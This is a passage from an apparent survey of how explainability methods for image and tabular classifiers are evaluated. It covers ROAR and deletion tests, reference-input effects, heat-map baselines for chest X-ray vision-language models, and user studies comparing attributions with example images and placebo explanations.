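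Smooth maps have the opposite advantage. In Hooker's examples, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely scattered pixels. A network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind, towards blurry maps, in both ROAR and a related metric called ROAD. The CIFAR-10 results in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* fit this account. The paper's own method came slightly behind Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps, but drew level after the researchers smoothed its maps, even though smoothing adds no information about the network.

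This weakens Hooker's positive results more than the negative ones. Neither a random ranking nor an edge filter produces a smooth map, so SmoothGrad-Squared may have beaten both because its maps are smooth. The missing baseline is a soft blob in the middle of the photograph, which ignores the network but would also remove many whole objects, because photographers tend to centre their subject.

### How the reference input picks the winner

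Researchers who can't afford to retrain still use deletion and insertion, and must decide what a removed pixel turns into. In a linear model, where f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the effect of this decision is easy to calculate. Overwriting pixel i with a reference value r lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − r). Take two pixels:

| Pixel | Weight w | Value x | Drop when removed to black (r = 0) | Drop when removed to grey (r = 0.5) |
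|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A method that ranks A first wins the deletion test with a black reference and loses it with a grey one, even though the model and the explanation are the same in both cases.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved the general version in *Back to the Baseline*. For linear models, if removed pixels are set to zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which covers one area at a time) and RISE (which covers many random areas and averages the results) all get the best possible deletion score. If the tester adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the pixel's own value no longer affects the calculation, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

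They found the same instability in practice. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and changing only the reference input. The reference inputs were noise, a single value such as the mean, shuffled or locally averaged pixels, and versions of the photograph with part of its frequency spectrum preserved. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the reference input, both for the ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, so anyone who wants a particular method to win can look for a reference input that favours it.

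Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 reference inputs, but Picard and colleagues don't think this makes insertion trustworthy. They measured how far out of distribution each partly restored image was by its distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's activations. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far out of distribution, so a method scores well mainly by bringing them back into distribution quickly. Deletion starts from the intact photograph, and 80% of its score came from images that were still fairly normal.

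None of the existing reference inputs that Picard's team tried removed information well without also making the images strange. The network confidently assigned a class to most of them when shown nothing else, so they were not empty inputs for it. The team therefore generated a reference image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer to zero, which gave a better compromise. The test still isn't neutral, because in a linear model any fixed reference image suits some rankings better than others. It is safer to compare a method with the random ranking under several reference inputs and credit it only if it wins under all of them.

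A test can also favour Integrated Gradients more subtly, because the method needs a reference input. If that input is the same grey the test uses, the method gives the pixels above scores of 0.6 and 1.0, exactly the drops the test will measure. To avoid this, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, varied the method's reference input and the test's replacement values separately. They worked with tabular data, such as credit records, and avoided zeros as replacements because a median is more meaningful. For a category such as occupation, they substituted another valid category so that the altered record still described a possible person.

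### Tests where researchers know the answer

A tester can also compare the heat map with a region that should matter, instead of watching the network's output. The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on an object of the target class. Random maps can do surprisingly well, scoring 0.458 in the study by Zimmermann and Loho. Zhang's team used a stronger baseline that always points to the centre of the photograph.

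Suppose the centre of the image lies on the object in 70 of 100 photographs, so that always pointing at the centre scores 70, and a new method scores 75. The method may have succeeded on all 70 of those photographs and found five of the 30 off-centre objects, in which case it barely improves on pointing at the centre. Or it may have found 25 of the 30 off-centre objects and missed 20 of the centred ones, in which case it can find objects wherever they are, but with a high error rate. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to report results for the 30 off-centre photographs separately.

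*XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark by Clark and colleagues, makes the correct explanation more certain by using synthetic images whose class depends on shapes the researchers placed there. Edge filters are competitive with attribution methods on this benchmark, since a planted shape has edges that a filter will find whether or not the network detected the shape. The researchers know which pixels determine the label, but not which ones the network uses. A network may need only half the shape to classify an image, and a faithful map of that network would score lower for leaving out the other half.

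In medical imaging, radiologists' markings replace planted shapes as the reference, and the strongest simple baseline is a map that averages the markings from many patients. Because an enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, this map will overlap quite well with a new patient's marking without using the model or even the patient's X-ray.

A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used such maps to audit four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5), which take an image and a text and answer in text. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the design in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"). The team compared each model's attention map, which shows how heavily the model weighted each part of the image, with radiologists' markings on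 three public datasets and an extra group of patients with a collapsed lung.

MAIRA-2 overlapped best with the markings, followed by MedGemma and the two LLaVA models, but on typical cases none of the four was more accurate than the average anatomical map. Only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma localised findings from the image itself, and only on atypical cases, where the finding was far from its usual place.

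Even an excellent model has little room to beat the average map on typical cases, because a case is typical when the finding is where the average map puts it. On atypical cases the average map is bound to do badly, and a model can beat it just by highlighting somewhere else. A random map would be a more demanding baseline for those cases. The clearest negative evidence is that the two LLaVA models did not show image-based localisation even where the anatomical baseline was weakest.

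The models may also be using anatomy the way the baseline does. According to The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, localisation got worse when the team withheld diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. A model that has already diagnosed an enlarged heart can highlight the heart without having found evidence there.

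Two radiologists also judged the maps on 124 cases and rated MedGemma above MAIRA-2, although MAIRA-2 had better overlap in the automatic test. According to The New Indian Express, the researchers' explanation is that a radiologist often needs to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader heat map can be more useful than a tight one. That is reasonable, but there were only two raters, and they were rating how convincing the maps were. Finding out whether either ranking predicts which map helps a doctor would require testing the doctor's performance.

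*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports worse results for MedGemma. On 637 cases from PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays, only 3.7% of the model's attention fell inside the box that marked the finding (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 4.4%). Shifted boxes received 4.2%, and two kinds of random box received about 5%. The interval includes the figure for shifted boxes, so there is no good evidence that the model avoids the finding, but it does not single it out either. This doesn't directly contradict the Hyderabad audit, which used other data and a different baseline.

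The same paper compared several attribution methods on 643 cases in which radiologists had outlined the finding exactly. For vision-language models, no method placed more than 22% of its total score inside the outline. The pointing game checks only whether a method's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline. The best method on that test succeeded 44 to 51% of the time but placed at most 20% of its total score inside the outline, so the pointing game alone would make it look much better.

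The team also tested two classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays. The classifiers' maps beat a shuffled baseline on every metric (p < 0.0001), so a good score was possible with these X-rays and metrics.

Comparing heat maps only with experts doesn't show whether they beat a simple baseline. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led a study of seven attribution methods on ten chest conditions. Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* reports that the methods consistently located findings less well than radiologists did, which is a good reason not to rely on them in a clinic. But a method that does worse than a radiologist could be far better than an average anatomical map, or no better at all.

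### Baselines as a check on the metric

If a heat map made without the network scores well for faithfulness, the metric must be flawed, at least for that set of images. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested 14 metrics this way in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They scored nine attribution methods and three "dummy" methods: a random map, a Sobel filter and a soft blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

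They first used Kendall's τ to check whether the metrics agreed. For two rankings without ties, τ is the share of method pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They called two metrics potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9, which means the rankings agreed on more than 95% of pairs. Two metrics of how concise a map is had a τ of 0.94 to 1.0, and two metrics of how stable it is had a τ of 0.88 to 1.0. None of these metrics measures faithfulness, the property that most papers claim.

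The dummy methods showed that the metrics do not always rank explanations reliably, and changing the reference input significantly altered the faithfulness scores. Some of these problems follow from how the metrics are defined. A stability metric measures how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly, so the blob, which never changes, gets a perfect score. A map counts as concise if its scores are concentrated in a small area, as they are in a narrow enough blob. One of the randomisation metrics gives a high score for a large difference between the maps for the predicted class and a random class. Fresh random noise is different every time, so it does well on this metric, just as it passes the weight-randomisation test.

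Different dummies can score well on different metrics, so testing against one dummy is not enough. The random map looks weakest to a human viewer, but it can do well on metrics that reward change, and the blob can do well on those that reward constancy or smoothness.

Hameed and colleagues built similar checks into the deletion test for tabular data. They trained a model on shuffled labels and plotted its performance as a horizontal line. If removing features pushes the real model below that line, the altered inputs are probably misleading it, since losing information should not make it worse than a model that had none to begin with. They also added four columns of random numbers to the data before training. A real feature that scores lower than the best of these columns is probably unimportant, and the tester should ignore results after that point in the ranking. The third baseline removes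 features in random order. Together, the three baselines show which part of the curve a researcher can draw conclusions from.

### Reading a tie

The right baseline for a test is the cheapest procedure that could win it without the network.

| Test | Baseline it needs | What could otherwise produce a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Random ranking, under several reference inputs | Strange images that disrupt the network |
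| ROAR | Random ranking and a central blob | A smooth map that removes whole objects |
| Pointing game | The centre of the photograph | Photographers' habit of centring the subject |
| Planted shapes | Edge filter | Shapes that stand out from the background |
| Overlap with doctors' markings | Average anatomical map; random or shifted boxes for atypical cases | The usual position of the disease |
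| Stability | Any fixed map | Ignoring the photograph |

A tie between a method and its baseline can mean that the heat map contains no information about the network beyond what the baseline provides, but it can also mean that the metric cannot detect the difference or that the images offer little difference to detect. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs to include something that should beat the baseline. If that also ties, the fault is in the test. *Attention Without Grounding* used the X-ray classifiers for this check, and Hooker's experiment on artificial data used the true ranking of the features.

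SmoothGrad-Squared's large lead over random shows that ROAR can separate one ranking from another, so the plain gradient's poor results are not due to an insensitive test. They could still be due to bias if ROAR detects smoothness. Running the central blob through ROAR on the same photographs would help settle this. If the blob scored close to SmoothGrad-Squared, a ranking made without any knowledge of the network could achieve most of that method's lead.

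How much a tie matters also depends on the claim. A tie on typical X-rays does not prove that a heat map is unfaithful, because a faithful map of a good model would also highlight the place where disease usually appears. If the claim is that the heat map helps to locate disease, the reason for the tie hardly matters, because a hospital could do just as well on those X-rays with the average anatomical map.

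## Do explanations help people more than seeing real examples?

Automatic tests don't involve the people who have to use the explanations. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked whether people learn more from two modern explanation methods than from a baseline that shows only the model's outputs. They had a practical reason to doubt it, because ordinary users had discovered from the results alone that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

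### Two animals with planted biases

To mark people's answers, the team needed to know what their model relied on, so they wrote a program, Two4Two, that draws two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other pair is further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The program stores the position of this second pair as a number from 0 to 1, which is at most 0.52 for Peekies and at least 0.48 for Stretchies. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely, so a network that used only the position of the legs could do no better than chance in that range.

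The program also controls the animal's colour (red to blue), the shape of its blocks (cubes to spheres), its posture, its position and the background colour. The team biased the animal's colour and block shape. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to tell them apart. This difference gradually disappeared as the legs became clearer. When the legs were clear, Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape gave no clue when the legs were ambiguous. A network could therefore learn to use shape, but it would add no information beyond what the legs provided. Posture and background colour were unrelated to the class.

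A network may not learn a planted bias, so the team measured what theirs had learned. They compared pairs of images that differed in a single attribute. The network outputs one number, the logit, whose sign decides the class. The team recorded how often changing the attribute flipped the sign, the median size of the change in the logit, and R², the share of the variation in these changes explained by a linear relationship with the attribute.

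| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 | Relevant |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 | Relevant |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 | Irrelevant |
| Posture: turning | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 | Irrelevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 | Irrelevant |

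Only R² clearly separates shape from posture. Turning the animal changed the logit slightly more than changing its blocks did, but it didn't push the prediction in a consistent direction. For someone looking for biases, it is sensible to call such a feature irrelevant. But a straight-line fit would also miss a regular effect that rises and falls with the angle, for instance if the network were less certain whenever it saw an animal end-on, so a participant who called posture relevant may have been right.

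### Fifty images in five columns

The team's baseline showed 50 images in ten rows and five columns, sorted by logit. Each column covered a fifth of the logit values, and the column labels ran from "very certain" for Peeky, through "unsure", to "very certain" for Stretchy.

Participants recruited online watched three short tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then studied a display and judged whether each of five attributes (legs, colour, background, shape and posture) was relevant or irrelevant to the system. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

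The first study tested whether the baseline left room for improvement. Fifty people completed it, and the team analysed 43 after excluding those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. Of the 43, 86% recognised that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did (P < 0.0001 for the difference). Colour was the second-strongest influence on the network, yet participants recognised its relevance no more often than chance.

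Written answers from the second study suggest a reason. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, so a few blue Stretchies were enough to convince them that colour didn't matter. Those who looked for tendencies coped better with the exceptions.

### Counterfactuals and concepts against the baseline

In the second study, Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to the baseline or to one of two explanation methods, with 50 images in every display.

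One method produced counterfactuals, images altered to change the prediction. The team's network was invertible, meaning that it can run backwards and turn its internal features into an image. It converts an image x into features z = φ(x) and computes the logit as w·z + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b a constant. To make an animal more of a Stretchy in the network's terms, the team added a multiple of w to the features and ran the network backwards:

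x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This raises the logit by exactly α(w·w). Each row of the display showed one animal turning from Peeky to Stretchy in five steps.

The concept method came from 2021 work by Ruihan Zhang and colleagues. It splits the activations of a middle layer into components and treats each component as a concept. The team computed ten concepts and kept the five that correlated best with the logit. Participants saw example images for each concept with the matching regions highlighted, but the concepts had no names.

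| Display | People analysed | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

The overall difference of 3.7 points between counterfactuals and the baseline was not significant (P = 0.441), and the groups were too small to show whether a gap of that size is real. The baseline scored 73.4% in the first study and 80.8% in the second, so two groups shown the same kind of display differed by twice as much.

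The exclusions also make the small lead doubtful. After reading the written answers, the team dropped 18 of the 80 people who had seen counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who had seen the baseline. If a confusing display produces confused answers, dropping the people who gave them makes the display look better. If all 27 had been kept and had scored 50%, the averages would be 76.7% for counterfactuals and 77.3% for the baseline.

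Counterfactuals did help with particular attributes. Everyone who saw them recognised that the legs mattered, and 82% recognised that colour mattered, where the baseline was weakest. This makes sense, because a row in which one animal changes colour as it becomes a Stretchy shows a tendency that people otherwise have to work out from 50 different animals. The team had not planned the attribute-by-attribute tests, but both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

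The difference went the other way for the background. The counterfactual images changed the background's colour slightly, by 0.045 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered, which accounts for nearly all the wrong answers in that group. The others thought the change was too small to count. A method that alters an image has to leave the irrelevant parts unchanged or tell people how large a change must be to matter.

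The concept group scored below 50% on every attribute. (The paper's text gives an overall figure of 31.7%, but the attribute scores in its table average 32.2%.) People shown an uninformative display would have scored about 50%, so the concept display must have misled them. Participants often expected a relevant attribute to have its own neat highlight. One ruled out the legs because "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Others realised that a highlighted animal could mean colour, shape or rotation, since all three occupy the same pixels.

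These explanations don't fully account for why about two-thirds of the group thought posture mattered and about two-thirds thought colour did not, although both belong to the same highlighted animal. The tutorial may have contributed. It used idealised examples to avoid giving away the answers, and people who had learned from clean highlights may have read messy ones as a sign that an attribute was irrelevant.

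### How fair was the comparison?

The concept method was at a disadvantage. Its original form describes a network's activations as a sum of parts that can only add to one another, which makes it natural to say that a part is present in a region. The invertible network also has negative activations, so the team had to drop this restriction. Parts can then cancel one another, and a strong one means less by itself.

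The resulting concepts were also only weakly related to the output. Their correlations with the logit were between 0.21 and 0.34, so each accounted for less than 12% of its variation. People may have failed because the display did not contain the answer. One way to test this would be to train a program to pick out the relevant attributes from the same concepts. If the program also failed, the problem would be the concepts rather than the people reading them.

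The baseline display went through several rounds of design, while the concept display stayed close to Zhang's original. The choice of network favoured counterfactuals, since an invertible network produces them exactly. The team also designed Two4Two to be hard for methods that highlight regions, and predicted before collecting data that concepts would do worse than the baseline. They defend the design by arguing that attributes often overlap in real photographs. For example, the same pixels of a face reveal both race and gender. This is a good reason to test overlapping attributes, but the result is evidence against only one adapted method in one display. A concept method could do much better on a network that suits it.

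The baseline also had an advantage unrelated to design rounds. A grid of outputs shows which attributes accompany a prediction, whether or not the network uses them. Cubic blocks went with Peeky legs in the data, so the "very certain" Peeky column would have been full of cubes even if the network had ignored shape. Participants scored 93% on shape, but they would probably have given the same answer about a network that used only the legs, and been wrong. The study didn't test this case, because both of the planted biases happened to influence the network. Counterfactuals could in principle distinguish a network that uses shape from one that ignores it. The obvious next test is to plant an attribute that correlates with the class but that the network ignores.

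### Photographs against synthetic images

Researchers who study a network's internals have a similar choice. To find out what a single unit responds to, they often use feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The synthetic image this produces is supposed to isolate what the unit detects. A simpler alternative is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most. Like the grid of Peekies and Stretchies, this method sorts real inputs by a number the network produces, but here the number comes from inside the network.

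In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic images with real photographs as explanations of units in Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all photographs. They then picked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% (±4) of the time with synthetic images and 92% (±2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors in percentage points. With no reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time. They were also faster and more confident with photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline.

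In a second experiment with 23 people, participants answered correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Accuracy was also higher with photographs when people saw only one strongly activating image. Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing units that were easy to interpret instead of choosing them at random, although with so few participants the study could have missed modest effects.

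One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural inputs. Their study tested only the most extreme activations and only one visualisation method, by Olah and colleagues.

A follow-up by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task that gave synthetic images a better chance of helping. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, photographs that activate it will usually contain whole faces, so a viewer cannot tell which part matters. A synthetic image might show just the eye. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit, made two copies, and covered a different square in each. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more. There were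 five groups, each with 50 online participants.

| What people saw, or the rule applied | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixtures of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose main object is less covered | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose covered patch had less contrast | 63% |

With synthetic images, participants scored about 7 points higher than with no aid, about 4 points higher than a rule that ignores the unit, and at most 1 point higher than with photographs. The two first authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

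Photographs also lost their lead in this task, possibly in part because both options are copies of the same photograph, so people can't choose by overall resemblance to the reference photographs. In the original task the options are two different photographs, and some participants may have picked the one that looked more like the references without forming any idea of what the unit detects. Later work by Zimmermann's group is consistent with this, as it found that an automatic measure of how similar images look correlates with people's results on the original task.

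Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the original task to nine networks and 767 units, and kept about 76,000 responses after quality checks. People did better with photographs than with synthetic images in every network where the team tested both, scoring around 80%. The team then made the task harder for two of the networks by having people judge photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which are still unusually strong, instead of the most extreme ones in the dataset. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Photographs are therefore more useful for recognising the images that activate a unit most strongly, but neither kind of image helps people much in understanding how the unit responds to other images.

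Even the high scores do not come entirely from understanding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on two of these networks but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, because the weakly activating images let them rule out one of the options. Subtracting these scores from the published ones leaves a gain of 23 points for ResNet-50 (published score 83%) and about 26 for ViT-B/32 (80%), which reverses their order. The equivalent score for Inception V1 is unknown. But ruling out an option cannot fully explain why photographs helped people more than synthetic images, because they also helped more when Borowski and colleagues left out the weakly activating images.

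Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with a task in which people click where a feature appears in a new image. The scores are useful for comparing networks, which was the aim. But participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heat maps together, so the scores cannot show whether the synthetic image or the heat maps added anything to the photographs.

### Nearest training images against heat maps

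Examples can also help someone decide whether to believe a single prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people a photograph with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a heat map from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Another group saw a heat map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured by the classifier's activations.

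The analysis covered 320 people. About half judged general ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged dog breeds. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training images of it, so any benefit from the nearest images did not come only from showing people what an unfamiliar class, such as a lorikeet, looks like.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
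|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| … and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| … and EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| … and a model-blind heat map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| … and three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, nearest images were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the model-blind map, and no heat map differed significantly from any other. Nearest images can make a mistake easier to see. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, whereas a heat map highlights the bird whether the label is right or wrong. On dogs, nearest images and EP were both significantly worse than the confidence score alone. The nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and most participants were not dog experts.

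These scores depend heavily on which images the researchers chose. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, which the team had altered slightly to fool the classifier. Two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, so anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also recalculated the scores for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are correct. On dogs, nearest images then ranked first with 82.9%. They were the only display to beat an automatic rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 0.5, which scored 81.1%. The same display can therefore rank near the bottom or at the top, depending on the mix of images. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that explanations other than the model-blind map made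 people more inclined to accept the classifier's label. This raises accuracy when most labels are right and lowers it when most are wrong. Accuracy on a single mix of images cannot distinguish this tendency from a real ability to spot mistakes.

Heat maps do better in the recalculated ImageNet results. The best heat-map group reached 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for the confidence score alone, and nearest images also gained about four points. But all three kinds of heat map, including the model-blind one, beat the automatic rule by roughly 6 to 8 points, so at most about two of those points can have come from what the heat maps revealed about the classifier.

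The study also gives a reason to distrust automatic scores as a measure of usefulness. For correctly classified photographs, the team compared how well each heat map located the object with how well people did using it. The correlation was never above 0.22, and it was negligible for Grad-CAM on dogs and for EP.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six shown nearest images averaged 76.7%, and the five shown Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The difference is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with groups this small, though the paper calls it a significant advantage.

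Recent studies have begun to use examples as the baseline for comparison. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) proposes choosing examples that are more representative of their class and compares them with plain nearest neighbours. Participants with the new examples answered faster (12.9 seconds on average instead of 15.7) and were better at identifying misclassifications. The reported effect on accuracy is an interaction (P = 0.008), so the benefit depended on the type of judgement. The same pattern could appear if the new examples simply made people more suspicious of every label, so the number of correct labels they rejected matters as much as the number of mistakes they caught.

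Examples have also helped people judge text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive writing using the two most similar examples, heat maps from LIME, or heat maps that highlighted words at random. All three reliably improved people's decisions. Since even the random heat maps helped, the improvement doesn't show that people learned anything about the model from either the examples or LIME.

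## Do explanations help people more than a placebo or no explanation?

Experiments that compare explanations with a placebo, no explanation or both have found that explanations help people with some tasks and not with others. Lai and Tan needed a placebo to discover that even random highlighting helps people spot deceptive writing.

### Predicting what a model will do

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) measured simulatability in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because it indicates that a person understands why the model behaves as it does. They used two tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim outlined in 2017. The first was forward simulation, the task in the bird example. The second was counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

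Hase and Bansal made four design choices to stop people from scoring well without understanding the model. One was to test people on different inputs from the ones explained to them, because an explanation can give away the answer, as when LIME displays a predicted probability. Another was to measure accuracy with unexplained examples first, so that the explanations got no credit for what people learn from examples alone.

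The third choice was to use equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. One of their networks was right 83% of the time, so in an ordinary sample a person who knew the true answers could have guessed its prediction 83% of the time without knowing anything about it. Finally, they made people answer every question. If people can skip questions, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs looks better than it is.

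The study collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The tests used two networks, one that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test.

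The table shows how much people's accuracy changed after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals. It counts each answer twice, once by type of data and once by type of task.

| Method | What people saw | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights from a simple model fitted around the input | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
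| Anchor | Conditions that nearly guarantee the prediction | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that flip the prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |
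| *Accuracy before explanations* | | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Only two of the 20 changes are significant: LIME on income (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, and neither result would remain significant after correction for the ten comparisons in its half of the table. But the intervals are so wide that the study could have missed gains of five or even ten points. The prototype result is also limited because prototypes are part of the network that makes the prediction, so people in that group were predicting the outputs of a different network from everyone else.

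Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that participants all first took the test without explanations, so practice could have raised their later scores. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have measured this effect. Many of the score changes are close to zero, so practice probably added little, unless the explanations lowered scores enough to cancel out the gain.

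An explanation can be accurate and still not help, as one of the paper's examples shows. Anchor gave a single condition for a positive prediction, that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word, so the condition no longer applied and people could conclude nothing from it.

People also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers in the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same, so a modest link is still possible. The composite explanations were among the best rated for both kinds of data, but they raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

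### Random weights as a placebo

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo in an online experiment with 796 people. Participants compared two models that predict Airbnb prices. In each of ten trials, they saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, along with a bar chart of the features that most affected each model's predictions. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. The team had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings and tested both in New York, so the New York model was always the right answer.

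The placebo charts looked like the real ones, but the team drew their weights at random from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and favours no feature over another. The real charts showed either the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso regression) or the output of SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's effect on the prediction over all combinations of the other features. One version of the data had 19 numeric features, and the other had eight more, most of them categorical.

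| Chart | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

SHAP scored 6.8 points above the placebo overall, while lasso scored 0.6 points below it and ridge 3.9 points below. With 27 features, SHAP scored 19.5 points above guessing, but even the placebo scored 10.2 points above. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people shown placebo charts chose the model with the smaller error on the screen. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten trials with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the placebo scores.

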